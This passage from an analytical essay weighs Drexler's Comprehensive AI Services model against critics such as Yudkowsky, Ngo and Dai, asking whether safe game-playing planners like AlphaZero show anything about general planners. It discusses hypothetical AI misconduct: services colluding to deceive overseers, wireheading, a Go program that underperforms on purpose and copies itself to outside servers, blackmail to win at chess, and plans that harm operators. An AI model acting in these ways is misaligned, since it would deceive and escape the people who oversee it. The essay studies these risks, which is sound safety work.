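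In Section 27, Drexler makes a similar case for strategy. He accepts that the need for speed will push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as when to launch a defensive missile or make a financial trade, but strategy usually allows more time. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer people a set of excellent options. In the talk, Drexler imagined a commander asking for plans that balance damage to the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion in different ways. He expects senior people to keep such choices for themselves because they will not want to give up power.

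Drexler applies the same approach to curing cancer. Nate Soares of MIRI had used this example to warn that a superintelligent system might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. In section 28, Drexler replies that nobody would set up medical research as one task for one machine. The work includes developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating money, reviewing proposals and treating patients, and the law already requires human oversight of the most sensitive parts. Developers can automate each kind of work without first fully defining human welfare.

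Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, made what may be the most serious objection in the comments on Shah's summary. Suppose somebody asks a planning service for a plan to cure cancer. The service works for a limited time on a limited budget, delivers its plan and stops. Dai asked why these limits would prevent the plan from including deceiving anyone who might interfere, or even causing human extinction.

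Shah conceded that he had been wrong to think the limits on the service would prevent this. The dangerous subgoals would now be "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He thought this made them easier to deal with, since people could inspect the plan or ask for one that interprets their request sensibly. But he admitted he couldn't really say why.

The exchange shows that a "bounded task" can mean two things. The limit can apply to the work of making a plan, or to the outcomes by which the service judges the plan. Drexler's definition of a service, which requires bounded time and resources, guarantees only a limit on the work. A service that spends an hour on a thirty-year plan meets the definition, but if it scores plans by how the world looks in thirty years, its search is likely to consider plans that gather power. The difference is easy to miss in translation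 and Go, because the work and the outcome that matters both end when the text or the game is finished.

Some defenders of the model overlook this. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, argues that each service cannot plan for the long term because it is bounded. But in an email that Shah posted, Drexler wrote that flexible computation in pursuit of bounded tasks seems simply useful, "regardless of planning horizon". His strategic services would have to look years ahead, so their safety depends heavily on how they score plans and on the people who choose among those plans.

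Drexler wants several services to propose plans and others to criticise them. One objection is that superintelligent systems might cooperate to deceive people. Drexler answers in section 20 that such collusion is fragile. It becomes difficult when there are many systems with different training and information, when a single honest critic could expose the deception, and when the systems keep no memory from one problem to the next. Developers also have practical reasons to use separate proposers and critics, because varied proposals and independent criticism give better answers.

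Human choice may also become a formality. Ngo expected that once an AI adviser regularly gave strategic advice that a chief executive couldn't improve on, companies would see little reason to keep the executive. They might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Shah thought people could stay involved without losing much, as drivers do when they follow a navigation app but notice if it sends them down a closed road. Ngo replied that this amounts to letting the AI run the company while a human stands ready to stop it. Human checks work best when bad plans are easy to recognise, and a closed road is much easier to spot than a flaw in a plan that only a superhuman system could have written.

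### Keeping the services separate

Ngo summed up his objection to the CAIS model as a dilemma. It is harder to ensure that more powerful services are safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. For example, to write about Drexler's model, he had to keep an overall impression of it in mind and revise it as he went, and he did not see how separate services could share that work. A service that coordinates the others might solve the problem, but it would need broad knowledge and superhuman planning, and would have to stay in charge for long periods, which would bring back the original danger.

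Shah also expected unified systems to gradually replace collections of services. He agreed with Drexler that the collections would come first, because they need less computing power. But he thought recent AI research showed that training a whole system at once works better than designing its parts separately, as it already had in computer vision and language.

AlphaZero is modest evidence for Shah's side, because its network learned as a whole and it beat Stockfish, which relied on hand-picked features. But AlphaZero still kept its tree search separate from the network, so it was not fully integrated.

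Drexler replies in section 17 that a game is a single task with a single score, whereas general ability covers many tasks. In the 2018 talk he asked what reward could train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would call that one task. He also argues that separate components can learn more thoroughly. For example, a car that learns only from roads will rarely encounter a child running after a ball, but a separate model of human behaviour can also learn from playgrounds, where this happens often. Large language models have since weakened the first argument. Training one network to predict text has given it considerable ability in chemistry, Greek and programming, so a single objective can cover far more than Drexler's question implied, though this does not show that such a network has a single goal in the world.

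The two approaches can also be mixed. Another reader of Shah's summary described a language model that supplies a translation service, a keyboard's spelling correction and several text classifiers, all of which send back information about their errors to improve the model. Shah broadly agreed that such mixtures were possible, but thought their main drawback would be that the information passing between services became harder for people to understand. That would weaken one of the safety advantages of CAIS, because Drexler wants developers to monitor what passes between components even when they can't see inside them.

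Even if services work well separately, somebody may join them into an agent. Dai asked why a person couldn't link a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah suspected that Drexler would not call the result an agent in the relevant sense, because nobody had trained the whole system towards one long-term goal and people could still read the plans before the second service carried them out. Shah accepted that this did not clearly solve any major problem.

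Drexler acknowledges that people could combine services into a complete general agent. He presents CAIS partly as a description of how the industry works and partly as advice about how it should continue. He argues that people will follow this advice because an agent would offer them little they could not already get from services. Alexander was not convinced. In his Slate Star Codex review, he imagined a service that suggests better ways to make paperclips, which people review and use to raise production by 10%. He expected pressure to build an agent eventually, because one that could act on its own might do much better.

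Drexler's fallback is that superhuman services will exist before dangerous agents do, and that people can use the services to detect and contain the agents. Dai doubted there would be enough time. If services are easy to join into an agent, the two will arrive almost together. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a general agent requires some further breakthrough. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that it does, but admitted that the arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. Peter McCluskey, who defended much of the report in the same discussion, thought Drexler was relying on fairly responsible organisations to develop powerful services well before anyone else could, and to restrict access to the strategic ones. He found this plausible but considered it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

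### The dangers Drexler accepts

Drexler devotes section 14 of the report to the risks of his model. Criminals and hostile governments could use superhuman services, and companies could sell people entertainment or companionship that harms them while they enjoy it. Services could help someone build the kind of agent that Bostrom fears. Groups of services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. In the 2018 talk, he said he worried less about whether organisations could align their AI systems than about whether the organisations' goals were good for everyone else.

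Drexler's clearest example of a dangerous planner is in section 18. Suppose somebody takes a system trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and gives it full access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's shares would fall and then make them fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Drexler calls this example "unpleasantly realistic". The goal has no natural end, and the internet gives the system a vast range of ways to pursue it. He adds that keeping development, training and use separate gives people ways to control such a system, but that they can also merge these stages or misuse that control.

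## The objection that a game leaves out the open world

Drexler worries about the machine that moves money because its goal has no end and the internet gives it many ways to act. Critics such as Yudkowsky think the goal matters less. They think any planner that understands banks, computers and people well enough to do the most important work will be dangerous unless somebody solves the hard problem of making it safe. AlphaZero is not evidence against this view because it doesn't understand banks, computers or people.

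Drexler meant his 2018 talk to update a discussion that began when AI was rudimentary and people had to extrapolate from human thinking. Now they can look at real systems. Critics answer that AlphaZero is the wrong system to look at. Yudkowsky is not known to have replied directly to Drexler's remark about AlphaZero, so the argument below is reconstructed from what he and others have said about game-playing programs and about planning in general. His colleague Nate Soares came closer to a direct reply when he told Drexler that if developers split AI into services, either the services would miss what makes intelligence powerful, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of controlling it.

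### The argument in outline

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AlphaZero is safe because its model contains no computers, operators or off switch.
2. The tasks that would matter most, such as major scientific or strategic feats, need a model that does contain them.
3. A strong search for plans in such a model will find plans that acquire resources or get round people, and some of these will score higher than harmless plans.
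4. Safety in games therefore gives no reason to expect safety in those tasks.

The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone, since a planner that knows nothing about people is poor evidence about one that does. It removes a reason for confidence in powerful planners, but the reason to fear them comes from premise 3. Someone could agree that AlphaZero shows nothing about the open world and still doubt that planners there would work against people.

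Premise 1 is compatible with Drexler's point that AlphaZero also has a bounded goal, since AlphaZero has both limits at once.

### A Go program that learns about its computer

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes how a Go program might stop being harmless. He starts with AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, whose model covers only the board. The model leaves out even the code that determines the winner and issues a reward of +1 for a win. In training it plays a copy of itself, so it wins about half its games however good it becomes.

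Russell then imagines AlphaGo++, a more intelligent program designed more like a human-level system. It would not accept that the universe is a Go board, because that theory doesn't explain what produces its opponent's moves or its own decisions. By experimenting, it would work out how its computer and code operate and infer that other beings exist. It would try sending them messages in patterns of stones, and eventually persuade them to change the code so that it always received a reward of +1. Researchers call this wireheading, which means taking control of a reward signal instead of doing the task the designers wanted to reward.

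Russell's program differs from AlphaGo in computing power, but it also looks for explanations of whatever it observes and has a different goal, which Russell specifies as maximising the reward signal itself. A program that aimed only to win the current game could learn everything about its computer and still gain nothing from a reward signal stuck at +1. The story shows how a planner might learn about its operators, but what it does to them also depends on its goal.

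In a conversation with Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky said that programs like AlphaGo are more consequentialist than people are most of the time, because tree search is such a large part of them. When Alexander asked what AlphaGo was missing, Yudkowsky described three things that a scarier Go program might do. It might play badly on purpose so that people thought they had a chance and kept playing, which would give it more games to win. It might use a flaw in a network to copy itself onto poorly defended servers and play there. It might rewrite parts of its own code and test whether the new version won more often.

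Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was a weak consequentialist mostly because Go is such a limited domain. But his examples widen the program's goal as well as its model. AlphaGo tries to win its current game, while the scarier program, like Omohundro's robot, tries to win as many games as possible. The examples therefore don't show whether the wider model would be dangerous without the wider goal.

A program can also benefit from modeling more than the board, even when the game stays the same. Yudkowsky pointed out that a system trained to predict human Go games in detail might do better if it modeled what one player believed the other was thinking. AlphaZero learned only by playing itself, so it didn't need to model what anyone was thinking.

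In Carlsmith's terms, AlphaGo already does agentic planning but lacks strategic awareness, the knowledge of what would happen if it gained or lost power. A planner could acquire that knowledge without changing how it plans, so the method's record in games does little to reassure critics.

Yudkowsky stated nearly the whole argument in a discussion with Alexander about AlphaMiner, an imaginary program for the video game Minecraft. He thought developers might get away with training even a fairly general system if the training environment matched the one where they used it, nothing it did in training could hurt its operators, the score captured everything the developers wanted, and its general intelligence did not exceed the human level. He then said that all the problems of making AI do what people want arise because no known task that could save the world from other AIs meets these conditions.

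### Which tasks need a model of the world

Yudkowsky told Ngo that, even if things went well, there would be a period of only three months to two years in which just a few groups had human-level general AI. After that, he said, too many people would have it, and one of them would destroy the world. The first groups would therefore have to use their AI to prevent this. This is the kind of task Yudkowsky has in mind, and he calls it a pivotal act. His stock example is building tiny self-copying machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI. He used the example to show how drastic the act would have to be, and did not propose doing it.

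Many superhuman abilities fall short of this standard, and some of them did not worry Yudkowsky much. He agreed that it might be much easier to build a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent. It would need something like AlphaZero's search to guide it, but that search might be powerful enough even if the system never modelled itself. He said that if a computer-checkable proof could save the world, he would switch to working on that at once.

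Ngo suggested scientific problems as the next step up from theorems. Yudkowsky thought science would be more dangerous for several reasons. A computer can check a formal proof, but people usually have to judge a scientific answer. A scientist also forms hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist would have to model it. Designing an experiment is already a form of planning in the world, because it means searching for actions whose results will show which hypothesis is right.

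Ngo replied that modelling the world is a matter of degree, since reading a file of results from a particle collider is very different from using cameras to steer a body. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only analysed data it had no part in collecting might be safer than one doing active science, though more dangerous than one doing mathematics. But he couldn't think of a pivotal act that needed only this ability.

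Yudkowsky considered the same question for AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said that if designing tiny machines took the same kind of thinking as predicting protein shapes, a successor to AlphaFold could perhaps do it just as safely. He could imagine training producing an AI that specialized in engineering but never learned enough to understand the wider world, including people, much as a beaver builds dams without being good at everything else. He thought this was one of the more plausible ways to get lucky, but he did not expect it.

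In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo had doubted many of Drexler's conclusions, but on this point he was closer to Drexler than to Yudkowsky. He expected the first very capable systems to create wealth and useful science, and people to take the danger more seriously as a result. He also suggested smaller pivotal acts, such as monitoring AI projects well enough for the United States and China to trust each other in a joint project, or producing strong enough evidence of the danger to make leaders slow down. He predicted that Yudkowsky would not think these were enough.

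If only a pivotal act counts, premise 2 is hard to avoid, because nobody has described one that a system could carry out while knowing only a board or a list of axioms. If curing diseases and making better materials also count, systems with much narrower models might do some of the work. Carlsmith argues for the premise without relying on pivotal acts. He says that planners with strategic awareness would be useful for many tasks, that the most efficient ways of training capable systems may produce them, and that planning and strategic awareness may also emerge as a by-product as systems become more sophisticated. He put the chance of strong incentives to build such systems at 80%, assuming they become feasible.

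Ngo built on his remark about chess to argue against the premise. Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding had also needed far less general intelligence than people expected. He expected the same of theorem proving, programming, many office jobs and much of science. Language models have since become very good at programming, but they have broad knowledge of the world. Ngo was right that AI could master such tasks without first taking over the world, but these successes do not show that programs as narrow as AlphaZero could do the same work.

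### Why the danger is said to lie in the plans

Yudkowsky described a machine with no mind at all to counter the common picture of a dangerous machine as one that resents its owners. His machine is a kind of broken time machine that produces whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing the operators leads to more paperclips, it will produce an output that kills them. On this view, the danger comes from the fact that such actions work, and any search good enough to find what works will find them.

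A superintelligent planner would be weaker than this time machine, since it could not, for example, pick the winning numbers in a fair lottery. But Yudkowsky argued that it would not miss a strategy that people can see. Anyone who can think of a way to get more paperclips should expect the planner to do at least as well.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post by Raemon, explains the idea through a lightly fictionalised conversation with John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, before anyone has chosen a plan or acted on one. He says that most of the plans that work involve acquiring resources, and that most of these do so in ways that are bad for people. A plan to acquire resources is fairly simple to specify, but specifying one that also respects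 everything people care about takes far more information.

Some invented numbers show why asking for several plans might not help. Suppose a million plans would cure cancer and only a thousand of them would be acceptable to people. If a planner picks at random among the plans that work, each pick has a 0.001 chance of being acceptable. The chance that a list of 100 such plans contains at least one acceptable plan is

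1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

This is less than one in ten. If half the working plans were acceptable, the list would contain about 50 good ones. In chess, every plan AlphaZero can consider is acceptable because it consists only of legal moves, so a stronger search does no harm.

Nobody knows the true fraction for curing cancer. The calculation also assumes that the planner has no preference among plans that work, which is unlikely for a trained system. A system that learned from medical papers would probably start with plans like the ones doctors write. Raemon considers training the planner to produce only plans that seem reasonable, but isn't sure this would help, since the plans might only look reasonable.

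Ngo answered in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess, through writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and proving the Riemann hypothesis, to founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, yet it clearly fails for chess. Ngo was willing to concede that it works for taking over the galaxy, but he asked why curing cancer should count as dangerous too.

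Ngo and Yudkowsky had similar views on whether an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Ngo guessed that a safe system could, and Yudkowsky had told him that he could easily imagine an AI doing so before the world ended.

One reader proposed that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the line should fall at any particular difficulty rather than at half or ten times that. Another reader compared two ways of building a billion-dollar company. A specialised program might do it by trading shares very well. But a program that had to sell a real product against strong competitors would need to outwit people, and it might then notice that it could outwit its owners too.

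Another reader described how the chess case could go wrong. If somebody asks an AI with broad knowledge for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster, the AI might tell them to ask the grandmaster about his recent trip to Madrid, rather than suggest an opening. The grandmaster would realise that somebody knows about his affair and lose on purpose.

This example makes the critics' point better than Russell's or Yudkowsky's Go programs, because the goal is still to win a single game and only the model and the available actions have grown. It also shows that the incentive to use blackmail can be small. If ordinary moves already win 99 games in 100, blackmail can add at most one percentage point, and even a small penalty for harming people would outweigh that. In a related reply, Ngo agreed that more agentic systems would do such tasks better, but argued that a system could do them very well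 without being so agentic. Training a system to do a task very well therefore might not make it dangerously agentic.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use chess programs to explain what it means for a machine to want something. A chess program keeps working towards a win whatever its opponent tries, and it makes no difference to the opponent whether the program feels anything. *Learning to Want*, the online supplement to the third chapter, defines wanting as reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. It also argues that AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things.

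*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. If the objection is that machines lack feelings, it misses the book's argument, which doesn't depend on them. But the chess example also gives Yudkowsky and Soares little support. A chess program steers only what happens on the board, so it can want to win, in their sense, without wanting anything outside the game. They still need a reason to think that a more capable system would steer more of the world than its task requires.

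### Knowing about the world without having goals for it

Defenders of bounded planners often reply that knowledge about the world is different from goals about it. Drexler's translation system has a great deal of knowledge, but its only goal is to translate. Ngo started from a similar idea, suggesting that systems trained mainly on prediction would lack many of the mental abilities people use to pursue goals. His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do some reasoning but was hardly an agent and became incoherent in longer pieces of text.

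Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 worked by combining a huge number of shallow patterns. He did not expect systems of that type to become truly general just by growing larger. He also noted that GPT-3 had no setting for deeper search, unlike MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules for itself. He expected the dangerous system to have such a setting. Language models have since gained something like it, because developers now let them reason at length before they answer.

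The distinction between knowledge and goals does not affect the first two premises. It weakens the inference from a broad model to dangerous plans, but only for systems that do not search for plans. A translation system can contain information about off switches without comparing futures in which people use them. A planner with the same information does compare futures, so its safety depends on how it scores them and which ones it considers.

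Ngo therefore asked whether even a planner could avoid consequentialism, by producing plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without choosing its outputs for their effects. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water". A plan is a route to an outcome, so a system that finds good plans is doing consequentialist work however it operates inside. A system whose plans did not lead towards any outcome would be useless.

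Ngo then described a planner that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and returns a plan, without trying to change its own situation. Yudkowsky thought such a system was possible in principle and might be somewhat safer. But he doubted that ordinary training would reliably produce it, and he warned that a plan that killed the operators in a hypothetical situation might also kill them in reality. Somebody could also give the planner a description of the actual world, and it would then produce the same plans as the kind of planner that people feared, without acquiring any new desires.

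The exchange shows that a planner can produce dangerous plans for the real world without caring about it. It does not show that most of the planner's plans would be dangerous, since that depends on the goal. For example, a planner that scores plans only by whether they cure cancer gives no weight to harm to people, unlike one that also counts the harm.

Ngo next suggested influencing how the planner spends its effort. Perhaps training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Limiting it to short, general descriptions of a plan might reduce the manipulation further. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing tiny machines would be lethal even if it spent only 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. That share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. He added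 that a short answer can be safe or dangerous, depending on how hard it was to find. For example, a one-line program that tells Ngo to save the world is safe but doesn't help him do it.

This disagreement is about premise 3, specifically whether a search strong enough to find a brilliant engineering plan must also be strong enough to find a plan against people. Ngo proposed comparing how much reward a system gets from modelling people with how much it gets from becoming a better engineer. If nearly all the reward comes from engineering, training should mostly improve the engineering.

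Yudkowsky did not think human history supported this. Evolution selected our ancestors for skill at things like making hand axes and outwitting each other, never for building nuclear power stations, but the abilities they gained turned out to be useful for physics. He also gave the example of a system trained to drive red cars. Developers could in principle build one that cannot drive blue cars, but the first one that training produces will probably be able to drive both.

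Ngo thought people were a misleading guide to AI. Genes pass on very little knowledge, so each person has to learn about the world afresh, and our ancestors did so while competing with rivals to survive. Both pressures favoured agents. Yudkowsky agreed that neural networks differ from people in these ways, but he did not accept that the differences were enough to keep a very capable AI from becoming an agent.

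### Whether the abstraction fits real systems

On 14 September 2021, Ngo raised a more general doubt about consequentialism. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a large amount of it would be very dangerous, but suspected that the idea described an extreme case and would be a poor guide to earlier systems, where many other things would also matter.

Ngo's evidence was an earlier forecast by Yudkowsky. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had put great weight on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses its greater ability to make further improvements. Over the next decade, AI advanced a great deal without this, largely because companies trained neural networks with far more computing power. Ngo suggested that consequentialism might likewise be a powerful idea that becomes less useful when applied to messy, real systems.

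Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He said that another route to powerful AI had worked first, but that he had not been wrong about what self-improvement could do. He said his mistake had been to concentrate on the question Hanson disputed and neglect simpler ways AI might advance. He also said that good abstractions still apply in a messy world, though with some mess around them.

This defence weakens the idea as a basis for forecasting, because an idea can be right about its own subject and still mislead people about what will happen next. Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky's conclusion about extinction needed the extra premise that nothing else would break the idea of consequentialism or make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said people should state such premises openly. He also thought another surprise was quite possible before AI reached human-level generality. But he said that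 counting on one that happened to make AI safe was like expecting to win the lottery because the first number had come up.

Ngo's doubt applies to premise 3 as a prediction about real systems. It does not count against the idea that a perfect search through a complete model of the world would find dangerous plans. It also does not make AlphaZero better evidence for Drexler, since AlphaZero would behave just as well whether or not Yudkowsky's idea applied to more general planners. It does allow for a period in which AI is very useful but not very dangerous, which Yudkowsky expected to be short, probably under five years.

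In their conversation on 8 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky had come close to asking what distinguishes AlphaZero from a dangerous planner. Ngo asked what, in Yudkowsky's model, separated human-level chess players from human-level systems that could colonise galaxies. Yudkowsky said there was no very simple answer, but that part of it was the ability to learn new subjects. He gave the example of people working out how to breathe underwater and fly into space, though natural selection never trained them to do either.

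## A general learning method and a narrow trained player

The name AlphaZero refers both to a learning algorithm that mastered three games and to each player it produced, which can play only one. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a dangerous planner differs from a chess player partly because it can learn new subjects. AlphaZero's chess player lacks this ability, though the algorithm that trained it has it to some degree.

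*Truth From Zero* (2017), a blog post from the month of the announcement, describes AlphaZero as an algorithm that takes the rules of any two-player strategy game, plus a great deal of hardware, and trains a network to play that game almost perfectly. In symbols,

L(G, C) = f

Here L is the learning algorithm, G is the rules of a game, C is computing power, and f is the trained player. If the engineers change G from Go to chess, they get a different f. The Go player cannot make a legal chess move, because none of its 362 possible outputs represents one.

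The algorithm cannot learn every two-player game. It needs the complete state of the game as input, which rules out most card games, and a list of actions short enough for the network to give each one a probability. It also needs exact rules so that the search can work out the result of each move. A business negotiation meets none of these conditions. AlphaZero is therefore narrow both because each player trained on one game and because the algorithm cannot train a player for the open world, whose rules nobody can write down.

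### Learning and competence

Drexler argues in section 2 of his report that the word "intelligent" conflates two qualities. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for doing something well. Humans usually have both qualities together, but a person can have one without the other. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming new long-term memories, the engineer could still solve hard problems.

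AI developers routinely separate the learning method from the trained player. They can stop the training, save the network and release it as fixed software. AlphaZero played its matches against Stockfish in this fixed form. Its search gathered information about the position on the board, but the numbers inside the network stayed the same from the first game to the last, and the player received no reward for winning.

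Section 18 of the report applies this to reinforcement learning. Drexler distinguishes the developers, the training system and the trained agent. The training system gives out rewards but does not seek them, and the trained agent works without them. He adds that rewards are often poor measures of value even during training. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, the scores of different games could not simply be added together, and researchers had to keep adjusting them so they stayed useful as teaching signals.

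A finished player has no reward signal, so it cannot take control of one as Russell's imaginary AlphaGo++ does. That is a good answer to one kind of story about dangerous AI, but a weaker answer to Omohundro's chess robot, which compares predicted futures without needing a reward. AlphaZero also keeps ranking positions by its value estimate after training ends, so removing the reward leaves the planner and its standard of success in place.

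The separation also lets developers test a fixed version before they release it and use experience from many copies to improve the next version. Drexler calculates that N copies gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, which is roughly what DeepMind exploited when it ran thousands of chips in parallel. He also argues that if developers promptly correct each new error, the chance that any particular copy will be the first to encounter it is at most 1/N. With a million self-driving cars, the risk to each passenger is very small. But some car has to make the error first, so the method works only for errors that people can survive and notice. Critics of bounded planners mostly worry about errors that people cannot survive or would not notice.

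A fixed network is also less reassuring when it is a language model. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its network. A general model can therefore finish a long job with information it lacked when its developers tested it. Drexler's distinction still holds for the network, but developers can no longer use it to determine everything the system will be able to do.

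Drexler ties general intelligence to learning. In section 3, he equates it with the ability to develop new capabilities, and notes that a system can do this by building another system, without changing itself. AlphaZero's algorithm is a small example, since it can produce a shogi player without becoming one. On this view, an AI industry could have general intelligence even if every product it sells is specialised.

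### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky drew a very different lesson from the same family of programs. In October 2017, two months before AlphaZero appeared, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence in his long argument with Hanson about whether AI's abilities might rise very suddenly, or "foom".

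As Yudkowsky remembered the 2008 debate, Hanson had expected progress to depend on knowledge built up in each field and on special-purpose parts made by many different companies. He had expected a system's basic design, or architecture, to matter much less. AlphaGo Zero seemed to show the reverse. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and had learned from human games. DeepMind merged the networks, trained the new system without human games or the centuries of Go theory behind them, and got a stronger player after three days of practice.

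Yudkowsky was also struck by how fast Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting. His case for sudden progress had rested mainly on AI that improves itself, but Go programs had made similarly sudden progress without doing so. He had not predicted AlphaGo, and he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

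Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he pointed out that humans had been studying the same closed system for centuries. He argued that anyone who still expected slow progress must assume that the real world contains facts that are very hard to learn, even for a machine that gets through centuries of human learning in three days. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

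Hanson replied within days that success at a single game had little bearing on his question, which was whether one small system could overtake the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He had never denied that an economy full of AI could grow faster than today's. Computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another good one. But most useful software, he argued, combines many tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part.

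When a reader objected that AlphaGo Zero must count for something, Hanson said he was treating it as the difference between having N simple tools and having N + 1. He had made a similar point about innovation in general in *How Different AGI Software*, during an earlier exchange about AlphaGo. He said there that a few advances are very large, but most of the value comes from many small ones.

The reader thought this overlooked that DeepMind had removed the complicated parts of the system, not just added a tool to it, and that the remaining tool played better alone. Another participant suggested that a long run of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would favour Yudkowsky. A single Go program could not provide such a run.

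AlphaZero extended the pattern slightly, since the same algorithm also learned chess and shogi. Language models extended it much further. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both used a simple, standard design and a huge amount of computing power to beat many specialised programs, sometimes without any extra training for the task.

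Yudkowsky later said that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise. More hopefully, he concluded that if computing power alone can take AI somewhat beyond human level, AI might stay at that level for a while before it begins to improve itself rapidly. Such a period would fit Drexler's expectation that people will use powerful services to prepare for dangerous agents.

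The evidence since 2017 largely supports Yudkowsky on the simplicity of learning methods, but safety is a separate question. His argument is about how quickly a general method can produce a superhuman player, while Drexler's is about what the player will do once it exists. AlphaGo Zero supports both arguments, because a simple method produced it very quickly and it did nothing except play Go.

### Could a narrow player become a general agent?

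Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue on philosophical grounds that AlphaZero could never turn itself into a general agent, one that can act in many kinds of situation. They start from the common view that action needs both beliefs and desires. Better beliefs do not supply desires, just as a better map does not give a traveller a destination. They say a machine desires an outcome if it tends to do whatever it believes will bring that outcome about, whether or not it feels anything.

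Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is general only to the extent that its desires are "productive", meaning that they can guide its behaviour in a wide variety of situations.
2. New desires come either from desires that the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. An unproductive desire cannot give rise to a more productive one.
4. A specialised agent therefore cannot become a general agent by improving itself.

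A rabbit's hunger is productive because it can produce different desires in different places. If the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, its hunger produces a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire is to reach a winning position on a digital board. That can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but the desire to move a pawn cannot produce anything broader. Jebari and Lundborg say that if AlphaZero wanted to win chess matches in general and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

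The second premise depends on a difference between beliefs and desires. Someone who believes it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but nothing they see there can show them that rain is worth wanting unless they already want something connected with rain.

Jebari and Lundborg direct the argument against Bostrom's suggestion that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously from a powerful search process. They accept that people could build a general agent on purpose. They also describe Iron Ore AI, a machine instructed to produce pig iron. At first it is too stupid to do harm, but it later learns that there is ore under people's homes. They answer that this machine was a general agent from the start, limited only by its low intelligence, and that developers are unlikely to build one by mistake.

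*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, posted on the Alignment Forum, disputes the second premise by considering where an AI's first desire comes from. A new network that is about to learn the video game StarCraft has no desires. After training, it wants to win, in whatever sense such systems want anything. The training process produced this desire by changing the network, so it did not come from an earlier desire.

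Jebari and Lundborg could call training an outside influence, as they do with natural selection. But the *Reply* points out that this depends on what counts as the agent. Training acts from outside if the agent is only the network, but from within if the agent also includes the program that updates the network. Bostrom's own example was a search process modelled on evolution, which resembles training more than it resembles a finished player thinking about what to want. Jebari and Lundborg's paper therefore gives good reason to think that a fixed chess player will stay a chess player, but much less reason to think that continued training on broader tasks will leave a system's goals narrow.

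The third premise also has a problem, which the paper's discussion of paperclips shows. A machine that wants to make paperclips may acquire a desire to get rid of people if it comes to believe they will try to stop it. Its original desire is unchanged, but that desire now guides its behaviour in many more situations because the machine has learned more. So how widely a desire guides behaviour depends partly on beliefs, which a learning system acquires. Jebari and Lundborg can reply that the paperclip desire was productive all along. But then a machine's behaviour while it is still ignorant cannot show whether it is specialised.

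One commenter on the *Reply* sharpened this complaint. GPT-3 learned to predict text written by people, who are agents, so it might learn to behave like an agent in order to predict them better. If every such case counts as another Iron Ore AI, the commenter argued, the theory can't be used to tell in advance which systems are safe.

Jebari and Lundborg also consider a robot lawnmower that notices sticks getting in its way and decides to remove the tree. They attribute this scenario to people crediting household robots with goals like "keep the lawn tidy". A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, mostly follows simple rules, such as turning in a new direction when it bumps into something. But a planner that predicts the result of each possible action and picks the tidiest one would have a reason to remove the tree.

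### One broad model or many narrow ones

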